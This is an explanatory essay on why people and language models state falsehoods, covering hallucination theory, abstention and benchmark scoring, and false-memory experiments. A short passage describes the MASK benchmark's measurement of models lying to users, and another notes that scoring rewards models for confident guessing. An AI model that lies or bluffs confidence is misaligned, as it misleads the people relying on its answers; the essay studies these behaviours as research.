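# Does intelligence prevent error? Misremembering, confabulation and lying in people and language models

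## Four ways to say something false, and what intelligence could do about each

People and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can say false things for different reasons, and intelligence affects some of these more than others. This helps explain why a chatbot can solve university mathematics and then give a wrong birthday with full confidence. Many people find that puzzling because they expect a more intelligent speaker to be more accurate.

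Suppose a police officer asks four witnesses to a robbery what colour the robber's hat was. The hat was navy blue, but all four say "green". The first never saw the hat and guesses out of ignorance. The second saw it, but a bystander was wearing a green hat and the witness now pictures that hat on the robber. This is misremembering, which means sincerely recalling something that did not happen, or recalling it differently from how it happened. The extreme case is a false memory, a recollection that feels genuine of something the person never experienced. The third witness has no memory of a hat, but when asked says it was green, adds that the man must have come from the football ground, and takes all this for recall. This witness is confabulating, which means filling a gap in memory or self-knowledge with a made-up account, without intending to deceive and without noticing. Certain kinds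 of brain damage produce confabulation, and healthy people do it too. The fourth witness remembers that the hat was navy blue but lies to protect a friend.

Three tests sort these answers: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker means to mislead.

| Answer | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
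| Guess from ignorance | No | Not firmly | Usually not |
| Misremembering | No | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | Usually not | No | Yes |

Misremembering starts from an altered memory, and confabulation starts from no memory at all. Both can produce the same answer, such as "green", so nobody can tell them apart from the answer alone.

### What makes a statement a lie

The theologian Augustine distinguished error from lying in *De Mendacio* (available in Latin and English at Logic Museum). He argued that a person who says something false while believing it does not lie. A liar has a "double heart" because he holds back what he thinks is true and says what he thinks is false. So a person can also lie by saying something true, if he thinks it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of such a lie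 from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

Augustine thought a sincere speaker could still be at fault for what we now call overconfidence. Someone who thinks he knows what he does not know is at fault even when he turns out to be right, because he "accounts an unknown thing for a known".

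Intention is harder to pin down than belief. Augustine imagined two men who know that robbers hold a certain road, each speaking to a traveller who distrusts him. The first says the road is clear, so that the traveller will disbelieve him and stay away. The second says there are robbers, so that the traveller will disbelieve him and walk into them. The first man lied if lying means willingly saying something false, and the second lied if it means saying anything in order to deceive. If lying requires both, neither man lied. The definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as traditional requires both: a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made to another person so that this person will believe it. *Lying and Deception* discusses the view of some philosophers that a person can lie without intending to deceive. The contested cases are rare among witnesses and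 chatbots, so the traditional definition is adequate here.

Honesty is then stating what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. The misremembering witness and the confabulating one are both honest.

Guessing is harder to classify. Someone who picks a stranger's birthday at random has one chance in 365 of being right, so they should think their answer is almost certainly false. Stating it as fact to someone who will rely on it comes close to lying. A similar guess in an exam doesn't deceive the examiner, who already has the answer.

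### How a language model is made, and what "hallucination" covers

Developers build a language model in stages. They first make a base model by tuning the adjustable numbers in a network until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, explains that no label marks a sentence as true or false at this stage. A base model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern. Given the words "she was born on", the model will still produce a date, because dates follow those words in the text.

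Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further, often by rewarding the answers that people (or another model) prefer. This turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It also reduces some errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among them. Post-training also affects how readily the assistant says "I don't know".

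Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Kalai and colleagues show how this can help with a question as simple as how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, went through the word letter by letter and counted one. The question is hard partly because these models receive the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters.

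Finally, developers can connect a model to a search tool, which fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. A search can supply a missing fact, but the model may then make a different mistake by misreporting the page. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the usual terms for these two kinds of error. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world, while a faithfulness error conflicts with the text or instructions the model received.

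Hallucination is the usual label for a plausible but false statement by a language model, whatever its cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Those dates look like guesses. A model may also hallucinate by repeating a common misconception, and it will then give the same wrong answer every time. So calling a statement a hallucination settles only the first of the three tests. Researchers still argue over whether "confabulation" or "bullshit" would be a better word.

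The other two tests need some stand-in for a model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model the same factual question several times in neutral terms and counts a consistent answer as its belief. If the answers vary, it records no belief. It defines lying as contradicting that belief so that the reader will accept the contradiction as true. The measure of belief is workable, but the measure of intention is weaker because the benchmark does not check intention separately. It uses scenarios, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false answer would plausibly deceive someone.

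### What "intelligence" measures in people and in models

Capability means how well a person or system performs across many demanding tasks. Psychologists usually measure people's capability with intelligence tests. People who do well on one part of such a test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns or repeating digits backwards. Psychologists call the statistical summary of this overlap the general factor, or *g*. An IQ score compares a person's performance with that of others the same age. Scores are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.

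Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set marking method, and combine the results of several into a composite score. This score is not an IQ, because it isn't based on a population of comparable individuals and it changes with the choice of benchmarks. Designers of intelligence tests also try to limit the advantage of specialist knowledge, whereas many benchmarks measure it deliberately. The general factor is a finding about how people differ from one another, so it doesn't justify inferring one skill from another in a model. That inference can fail badly, as the letter-counting example shows.

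Composite scores can also count willingness to guess, and so to risk a false statement, as part of capability. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

### Having the information, checking it, and deciding to speak

To avoid saying something false, a speaker must have the information, be able to tell whether he has it, and be willing to keep quiet when he does not. This division comes from Koriat and Goldsmith's (1996) *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, a memory study of people who could volunteer or withhold their answers.

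Risius, Staniloiu and colleagues (2013), in *Retrieval, Monitoring, and Control Processes*, turned the scheme into an experiment to test its three processes separately. Twenty-nine people watched a six-minute film about a dog lover who gets a cat. About two hours later, in a brain scanner, they judged 180 statements about it true or false, which tested what they had retained. After each judgement they said how sure they were, then either bet on the answer, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or withheld it and scored nothing.

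Monitoring, the middle step, means checking where a thought or candidate answer came from, and how far to trust it, before stating it. One measure of monitoring is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that are true. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster, in which it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Good monitoring also has to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

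Abstention is declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Whether a speaker should abstain depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A speaker who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the speaker should answer only if more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, only if more than 75% sure. Two equally able speakers will therefore make different numbers of false statements if they face different penalties. People can also answer less precisely. *Metacognitive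 Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* gives the example of a witness who is unsure of "navy blue" and says "dark" instead.

Koriat and Goldsmith found that people who are free to withhold answers make their reports substantially more accurate, though they usually report less. Memory researchers in this tradition define accuracy as the share of given answers that are right. AI researchers usually define it as the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts against it. From here on, "accuracy" has this second meaning.

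Two models from 2025 show how far apart the two measures can lie. OpenAI reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.) The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many false statements. The newer model seems to have skipped mostly the questions it would have got wrong, which takes monitoring as well as caution. If it had the same information as o4-mini and had skipped half the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right, not 22%.

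More recent models show the same trade-off that Koriat and Goldsmith found in people. Kalai and colleagues had four of them (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that this kind of check misses errors that a model makes consistently. It would also miss the error of a witness who misremembers the hat as green both times she is asked.

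### A strong claim and a weak one

One sincere false statement by a highly capable speaker is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Even an ideal speaker would sometimes have to abstain, because no amount of ability can reveal a birthday that nobody has recorded. Avoiding false statements also doesn't require much intelligence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a stored list and a calculator and output "I don't know" for everything else.

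The weak form is that intelligence lowers the rate of error. This is much more reasonable but harder to test, because it requires comparing more and less capable speakers, and the answer may differ between kinds of error. Ability probably helps most with ignorance, since capable people and models generally learn more. For misremembering and confabulation, knowledge of the world matters less than monitoring, and greater ability could help or hurt. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how far to trust what it knows. This example is an argument, not a measurement, but it is a fair reason to doubt that monitoring improves automatically as knowledge grows.

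There is no direct reason to expect intelligence to reduce lying. The witness who protects his friend has the information and knows that he has it. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, or what it tends to do in given conditions, and they class dishonesty as a propensity. A more capable speaker may have less need to lie, or may tell lies that are harder to catch.

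## Theory: why a better mind can still be wrong

René Descartes argued that a strong intellect does not by itself prevent honest error, and Plato argued the same about lies.

### Two old arguments

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes asked how a mind made by a perfect God could make mistakes. He answered that judging takes two faculties: the intellect presents ideas, and the will affirms or denies them. The intellect is limited, but the will can affirm anything, and error comes from affirming what the intellect doesn't grasp. So a person who withholds judgement whenever he doesn't see the truth clearly and distinctly will never go wrong. Someone who judges anyway and happens to be right is still at fault, much as Augustine thought.

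On this view, a better intellect lets a person judge more things safely, but the will remains just as free to judge things the person does not understand. Descartes did not expect to understand everything, but he thought that with repeated effort he could acquire a habit of withholding judgment when he did not.

The argument is sound as long as whatever seems clear is true, but the witness who pictures a green hat may picture it very clearly and still be wrong. Descartes thought God would not let him err about what he clearly and distinctly perceived, but he had in mind things like geometrical proofs. Ordinary memory has no such guarantee, so his rule prevents only the errors that a speaker has some reason to suspect. The rule is also demanding. Descartes kept it for the search for truth and accepted that in daily life people must often act on what is merely probable.

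In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates asks Hippias, a teacher who boasts of his arithmetic, who is best able to give a false answer when asked for three times seven hundred. Someone who knows that it is 2,100 can give a wrong answer whenever he likes. Someone who doesn't know may try to say something false and hit on the truth by accident. So the best arithmetician is also best able to lie about arithmetic, and Socrates extends the point to geometry and astronomy.

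Knowing the truth helps a liar more with some questions than with others. An ignorant liar who answers a yes-or-no question at random will tell the truth half the time. If he invents a birthday, he will be right about once in 365 attempts, so an expert has almost no advantage over him. A convincing lie also takes other abilities, such as working out what the hearer already knows.

Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same man. Aristotle objected in the *Metaphysics* that a liar is someone who chooses to deceive, not merely someone who is able to. Aristotle is right. Socrates gives a reason to think that ability makes lying easier, but it doesn't follow that able people lie more often. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities.

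### Memory as an estimate

Descartes blamed error on careless judgement, but some psychologists have argued that even a perfectly careful mind would misremember, because recall means estimating from imperfect evidence. In *Categories and Particulars*, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) showed people a dot inside a circle and then asked them to mark where it had been. People tended to place it too close to the middle of the quarter of the circle where it had appeared. The researchers argued that this bias is a side effect of a good strategy. When the memory of one dot is vague, shifting the estimate towards the typical position for that region makes recall more accurate on average. In *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) similarly found that people's memories of the sizes of pictured fruit and vegetables shifted towards the usual size for that kind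 of object.

A simple case shows why the strategy works and what it costs. Suppose cars on a certain road average 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of them travel at between 40 and 60. A witness saw one car, and her memory trace, meaning what she retained of that car alone, points to 70. Such traces are also typically off by 10. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, Bayes' theorem (the rule for combining prior knowledge with new evidence) gives each source a weight of one divided by its standard deviation squared:

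estimate = (50 × 1/10² + 70 × 1/10²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/10²) = 60 km/h

A witness who relied on the trace alone would have a mean squared error of 10², or 100. Combining the two sources cuts it to 50. But if the car was doing 70, this ideal witness will on average remember 60.

The improvement is an average over all cars, and it does not hold for the unusual ones:

| True speed (km/h) | Average recollection (km/h) | Mean squared error, trace alone | Mean squared error, combined |
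|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 60 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 60 | 100 | 125 |
| 80 | 65 | 100 | 250 |

For cars more than about 17 km/h from the average, about 8% of traffic, the ideal witness would have done better to trust the trace, but she can't know when she has seen one. She could give a range, such as "60, give or take 7". Over all cars, such ranges would contain the true speed about 68% of the time, as calibration requires, but for cars doing exactly 70 they would contain it only about 28% of the time. So a witness can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about most unusual events, which are often the ones the police ask about.

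A sharper memory reduces the error. If traces are typically off by 5 km/h instead of 10, the trace gets four times the weight of the average, the estimate rises to 66, and the mean squared error falls to 20. The estimate is still pulled 4 km/h towards the average, compared with 10 before.

Knowing more about traffic can make the pull stronger. Suppose an engineer knows that speeds on the road at that hour vary by only 5, and his memory is as vague as the first witness's. If his memory trace is 70, his best estimate is 54. He will be more accurate than she is about ordinary cars but less accurate about a real speeder. In this theory, greater ability lowers the average error without removing the bias, and better knowledge of what is typical increases the bias for rare events.

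The theory describes an ideal, and it best fits small distortions of size, place or speed. It does not explain memories of whole events that never happened, which laboratory experiments can also produce.

### Why a base model gets birthdays wrong

Kalai and colleagues reach a comparable result for language models. Even a model trained very well on error-free text will produce false statements of a predictable kind. They compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task they call "Is-It-Valid" (IIV), and show that a model that would judge badly must also make errors when it writes.

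To set up the test, take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the source of the training data. The other half are errors picked at random. A language model gives every text a probability, so it can serve as a judge: label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" if not. Here |E| is the number of errors and |V| the number of valid texts. The result is then:

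err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model mislabels when it serves as judge.
- |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model labels valid. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training source.

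The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge labels a false text valid, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the test contains it. If the judge labels some valid texts as errors, a calibrated model gives everything labeled an error the same total probability that those valid texts have in the training source. The valid texts can't account for much of that total, because each gets at most 1/|E| and there are only |V| of them. The rest must go to false texts.

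If a person's birthday never appeared in training, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and the model has no information about which is which. It therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge labels every date an error. It classifies the false half of the test correctly and the valid half incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. It labels nothing valid, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

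Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen, by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are for people whose birthday appears only once. Then about a fifth of further mentions would be for someone whose birthday the text didn't include. A base model can only guess at those, so it should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

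The number of birthdays seen once is used to estimate how many birthdays the model never saw. The birthdays seen once are not the ones the model gets wrong, since a model that memorised its training text would get them right. The figure of 20% is approximate, because the full theorem subtracts some terms that shrink as the training text grows. With δ at zero, the theorem's formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

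More intelligence does not lower this minimum, because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do, however advanced.

Other errors in the same framework do disappear as models improve. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both sentences and is wrong half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. Errors in counting the letters in DEEPSEEK also disappear with better models.

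Invented references fit the theory less well. Published works usually appear many times in the training text, so the formula gives a low minimum error rate for them, yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. That may be true, but it means that a real model's error rate can be far above the minimum.

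### What the result depends on

The birthday result assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no clue to another. Many real facts are only partly arbitrary. A person's first name and country give clues to the decade of their birth, and a more capable model can use such clues to do better than chance. The result also assumes that training questions resemble the questions users ask and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these two conditions fail, so assuming them does not exaggerate the problem.

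The most important assumption is that δ is small. "Calibration" here refers to how often the model produces certain texts compared with the training source, not how well its stated confidence matches the truth. In a base model, δ should be small. If it were large, raising or lowering the probability of all the texts above the threshold together would improve the model's predictions, so training would make that change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and it became less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

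The theorem sets no minimum error rate for a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, because that model has a large δ. Suppose the training source answers a question with the correct date 80% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 20%. As a judge, the model mislabels the correct date, which makes up 40% of the test, so 2 × err_iiv is 80%. But it gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% where the source gives it 20%, so δ is also 80% and the two cancel. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not have the same effect, because the theorem already allows for them, so the model has to give that answer more often than its training text does.

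Abstaining means giving up this sort of calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that even an uncalibrated model can't produce new statements without making errors. They work in an earlier and simpler framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024), and use "innovation" for the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Suppose one in a thousand of the plausible statements absent from that data is true, and the model cannot tell which. If 10% of its output is new, then on average 9.99% of its output will be false, however much text it was trained on.

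This conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but in many other cases it ignores the ability to reason, since an able speaker can work out that a new sum is correct without having read it anywhere. The framework also defines facts oddly. Das and Srivastava explain that for a model trained on text sampled from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about arbitrary facts.

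### When guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, so the birthday result does not explain why finished assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. By their rule, a speaker should answer only when more than *L*/(1 + *L*) sure, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The table applies the rule to four penalties and adds what a speaker can expect to score by answering:

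| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −8.97 |

Ordinary exams and most benchmarks use the scoring in the top row, where even a hopeless guess is worth slightly more than a blank. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which put the threshold at 20%, the chance of guessing right at random. Some newer benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, also deduct points for wrong answers.

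Even a small penalty for errors can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini narrowly beats GPT-5-thinking-mini when there is no penalty, but loses when the penalty is above about 0.04 points per error. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both worse than the zero a program would get by answering nothing.

Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA questions to the four models from their repeated-answer experiment, with and without a statement of how much credit abstaining would receive. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 without the statement and 0.18 with it, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by less. So part of the guessing happens because the models haven't been given the scoring rule, and a one-sentence instruction reduces it.

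Instructions did not solve the problem, however. All four models, which were among the most capable of late 2025, abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they all had negative scores when the penalty was three or nine points. A score is negative when a model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below the confidence threshold. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, the models were right less than 75% of the time, so they still overestimated what they knew.

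The mathematics of the incentive is simple and hard to dispute, but how far it explains the behaviour of real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. They also point out that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. An assistant therefore has to judge the stakes itself, and a test with stated penalties does not measure how well it does that.

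### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made a much stronger claim: no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. Journalists have since repeated it as an established limit of the technology. The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. Every language model is a computer program, and it is possible in principle to number all such programs and all possible questions. The proof then defines the correct answer to each question as something that no program up to that number outputs, so the correct answer to question 57 is one that none of the first 57 programs gives. Program 57 is therefore wrong about question 57 and every question after it. More data or better training can't help, because the improved model is also a program on the list.

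Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every program hallucinate. The theorem is valid, but it shows only that such a set exists. They construct the set to make programs fail, and there is no reason to think that facts about birthdays or medicines resemble it. The theorem also covers a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, which counts as hallucinating on infinitely many questions. "Hallucination" here therefore includes honest abstention, which is not a false statement in the ordinary sense.

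Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their program answers from a stored list or with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates if "I don't know" counts as acceptable. They accept that there are limits on what any computer can work out. For example, no machine, however intelligent, can be expected to decrypt every well-encrypted message, but it can still answer "I don't know" when it fails.

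In their reply, Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small without relying on abstention. A model could still get infinitely many questions wrong, because the chance of anyone asking a question from an infinite set can be very low. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million letters, but hardly anyone will ever ask one.

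It may be impossible to collect enough data, though. Suzuki and colleagues make no assumption about how the answers to different questions are related, so in the worst case a model can learn each answer only by being shown it. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Most of these are gibberish, and real questions have patterns, so actual models need far less data. Still, the proof does not solve the practical problem Kalai and colleagues identified, which is that some facts appear in no training text.

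Some claims that hallucination is inevitable also depend on defining it broadly. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) presents hallucination as intrinsic to anything that learns, and one of its two measures of hallucination is the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones. By that measure, a model that produced only true statements, but in the wrong proportions, would still be hallucinating to some degree.

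### Wrong answers from a model that has the facts

The birthday results concern facts that a model lacks. A model can also answer correctly about each of two facts when asked separately, then go wrong when it has to use them together. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training text, which links short distances with walking so often that the association outweighs the need to bring the car.

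They tested the idea on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, with web search switched off. Each question had a short biography that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out, and the model had to choose between the two names. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the deciding fact for each scientist. This let them count the errors a model made even though it had answered both of these check questions correctly:

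| Model | Setting | Wrong choices | Both checks correct | Wrong choices when both checks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
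| GPT-5.2 | High thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High thinking | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting, 61% of the wrong choices came after two correct checks. Some of those correct checks may have been lucky, but probably too few to explain this many errors. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly, and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rate calls for some caution because the researchers used a Gemini model to write the questions. When the researchers gave the models both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the two scientists well enough, but had difficulty recalling the right fact when the question called for it.

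These errors resemble those of the ideal witness, who remembers a fast car's speed as closer to that of ordinary cars than it was. But the witness gives her evidence its proper weight, whereas in the main theorem of Hu and colleagues the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidate answers, so the more frequent association determines the answer. This assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to explain. They extend it to cases where the prompt has a limited influence, but they cannot check how often an association occurs in the training text, because the companies don't publish that text.

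Their own data also contradict a simple version of their theory. If only frequency in the training text mattered, models should make more errors when the wrong candidate is the more famous scientist. Instead, every configuration made fewer errors in those cases. GPT-5.2 on its high setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular prize or university. This could be right, but it is harder to test.

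The models in this experiment had to choose one of two names and could not abstain, so it does not test the birthday result. But Hu and colleagues also gave the same questions to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tried several standard methods of detecting its wrong answers from signs of uncertainty. These methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abstaining when unsure would therefore have prevented few of the errors, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A method that checked the answers against the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

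## Laboratory experiments: how ordinary memory produces false memories

In laboratory experiments, healthy people have recalled words nobody spoke, road signs that weren't there and childhood mishaps that never happened.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett usually gets the credit for the first such experiments. In *Remembering* (1932), he described giving people a folktale, "The War of the Ghosts", and having them retell it several times. Their versions seemed to drift from the original. Bartlett distinguished reproductive memory, accurate recall by rote, from reconstructive memory, in which a person fills in missing parts while remembering and often gets them wrong.

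The distinction has held up better than the experiment. Roediger and McDermott point out in *Creating False Memories* (1995) that Bartlett published sample retellings but no totals or averages, and that nobody had yet reproduced his result by having the same person retell a story repeatedly. People's recall of the folktale improved with repetition when the delays were short, but Bergman and Roediger reported a successful replication in 1999 using longer delays. Bartlett's other procedure, in which each person retells the previous person's version, replicates well but reveals little about how one person's memory changes.

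### Questions and suggestions that change a report

Loftus and Palmer (1974) found that a single verb could change what people reported. They showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they either "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Students who read "smashed" gave higher speeds. The verb might only have influenced their guesses, so in a second experiment Loftus and Palmer brought people back a week later and asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but people who had earlier read "smashed" were more likely to say yes. The new question didn't contain the verb, so this result is better evidence of a changed memory, though some people may have inferred that there was glass from a vague belief that the crash was bad.

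Later experiments used a three-stage procedure, which Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024) describe in *False memories in forensic psychology*. People first watch an event, such as a traffic accident at a junction with a stop sign. They then read an account or answer questions that mention a yield sign, while a control group reads only about "a traffic sign". Finally, everyone chooses the sign they remember seeing. People who read about a yield sign choose it more often than the control group does, and psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

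The effect can occur without the suggestion overwriting any memories. Suppose 60 out of 100 witnesses remember the stop sign and 40 never noticed it. With no suggestion, the 40 guess, half of them correctly, and the group scores 80%. If all 40 instead pick the yield sign because they read about it, the score falls to 60%, although nobody's memory of the stop sign has changed. Those 40 may believe they saw a yield sign, or may trust what they read.

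*False Memory ≠ False Memory*, by Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013), gives an idea of the size of the effect. They showed 120 students two minutes of security footage of an armed robbery at a jeweller's, then gave them false information about three details, either in a written statement supposedly from another witness or from an actor during a discussion. The false information produced about one extra error for every five misleading details on a multiple-choice test, and about one for every ten when people described the robbery in their own words. The written statement had more influence than the actor. Warning half the students before a second test a week later made no difference. That counts somewhat against the idea that people were just taking another witness's word, although the warning was only moderately strong.

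### Words that were never on the list

False memories can also arise without anyone suggesting them. In 1959 James Deese made lists of the words people most readily associate with a given common word, then read out each list without that word. Roediger and McDermott revived the method, now known as the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. Their list for the missing word "sleep" was bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn, drowsy.

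In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each one. The experimenters told them not to guess. They wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists and any other wrong word after only 14%, so they weren't guessing freely. On a later recognition test, they accepted 84% of the missing words, 86% of the real ones and 2% of unrelated words. They were sure they had heard 58% of the missing words.

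In the second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They tried to recall the words after half the lists and did arithmetic after the other half. When recalling, they wrote down the missing word 55% of the time, compared with only 47% for real words from the middle of the lists. They then took a recognition test, and for each word they said they had heard, they also said whether they "remembered" it or just "knew" it had been there. To "remember" a word meant reliving the moment of hearing it, perhaps with the speaker's voice or a thought they had at the time.

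| Type of word | Accepted as on the list | "Remembered", of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real word, list recalled earlier | 79% | 72% |
| Real word, list not recalled | 65% | 63% |
| Missing word, list recalled earlier | 81% | 72% |
| Missing word, list not recalled | 72% | 53% |

Students accepted only 16% of the missing words when they hadn't heard the matching lists, so the lists caused most of these errors. People often reported reliving something that had not happened, although Roediger and McDermott had expected the missing words to feel merely familiar, as wrongly accepted words usually had in earlier experiments. Trying to recall a list also made these false memories more common and more vivid on the later test.

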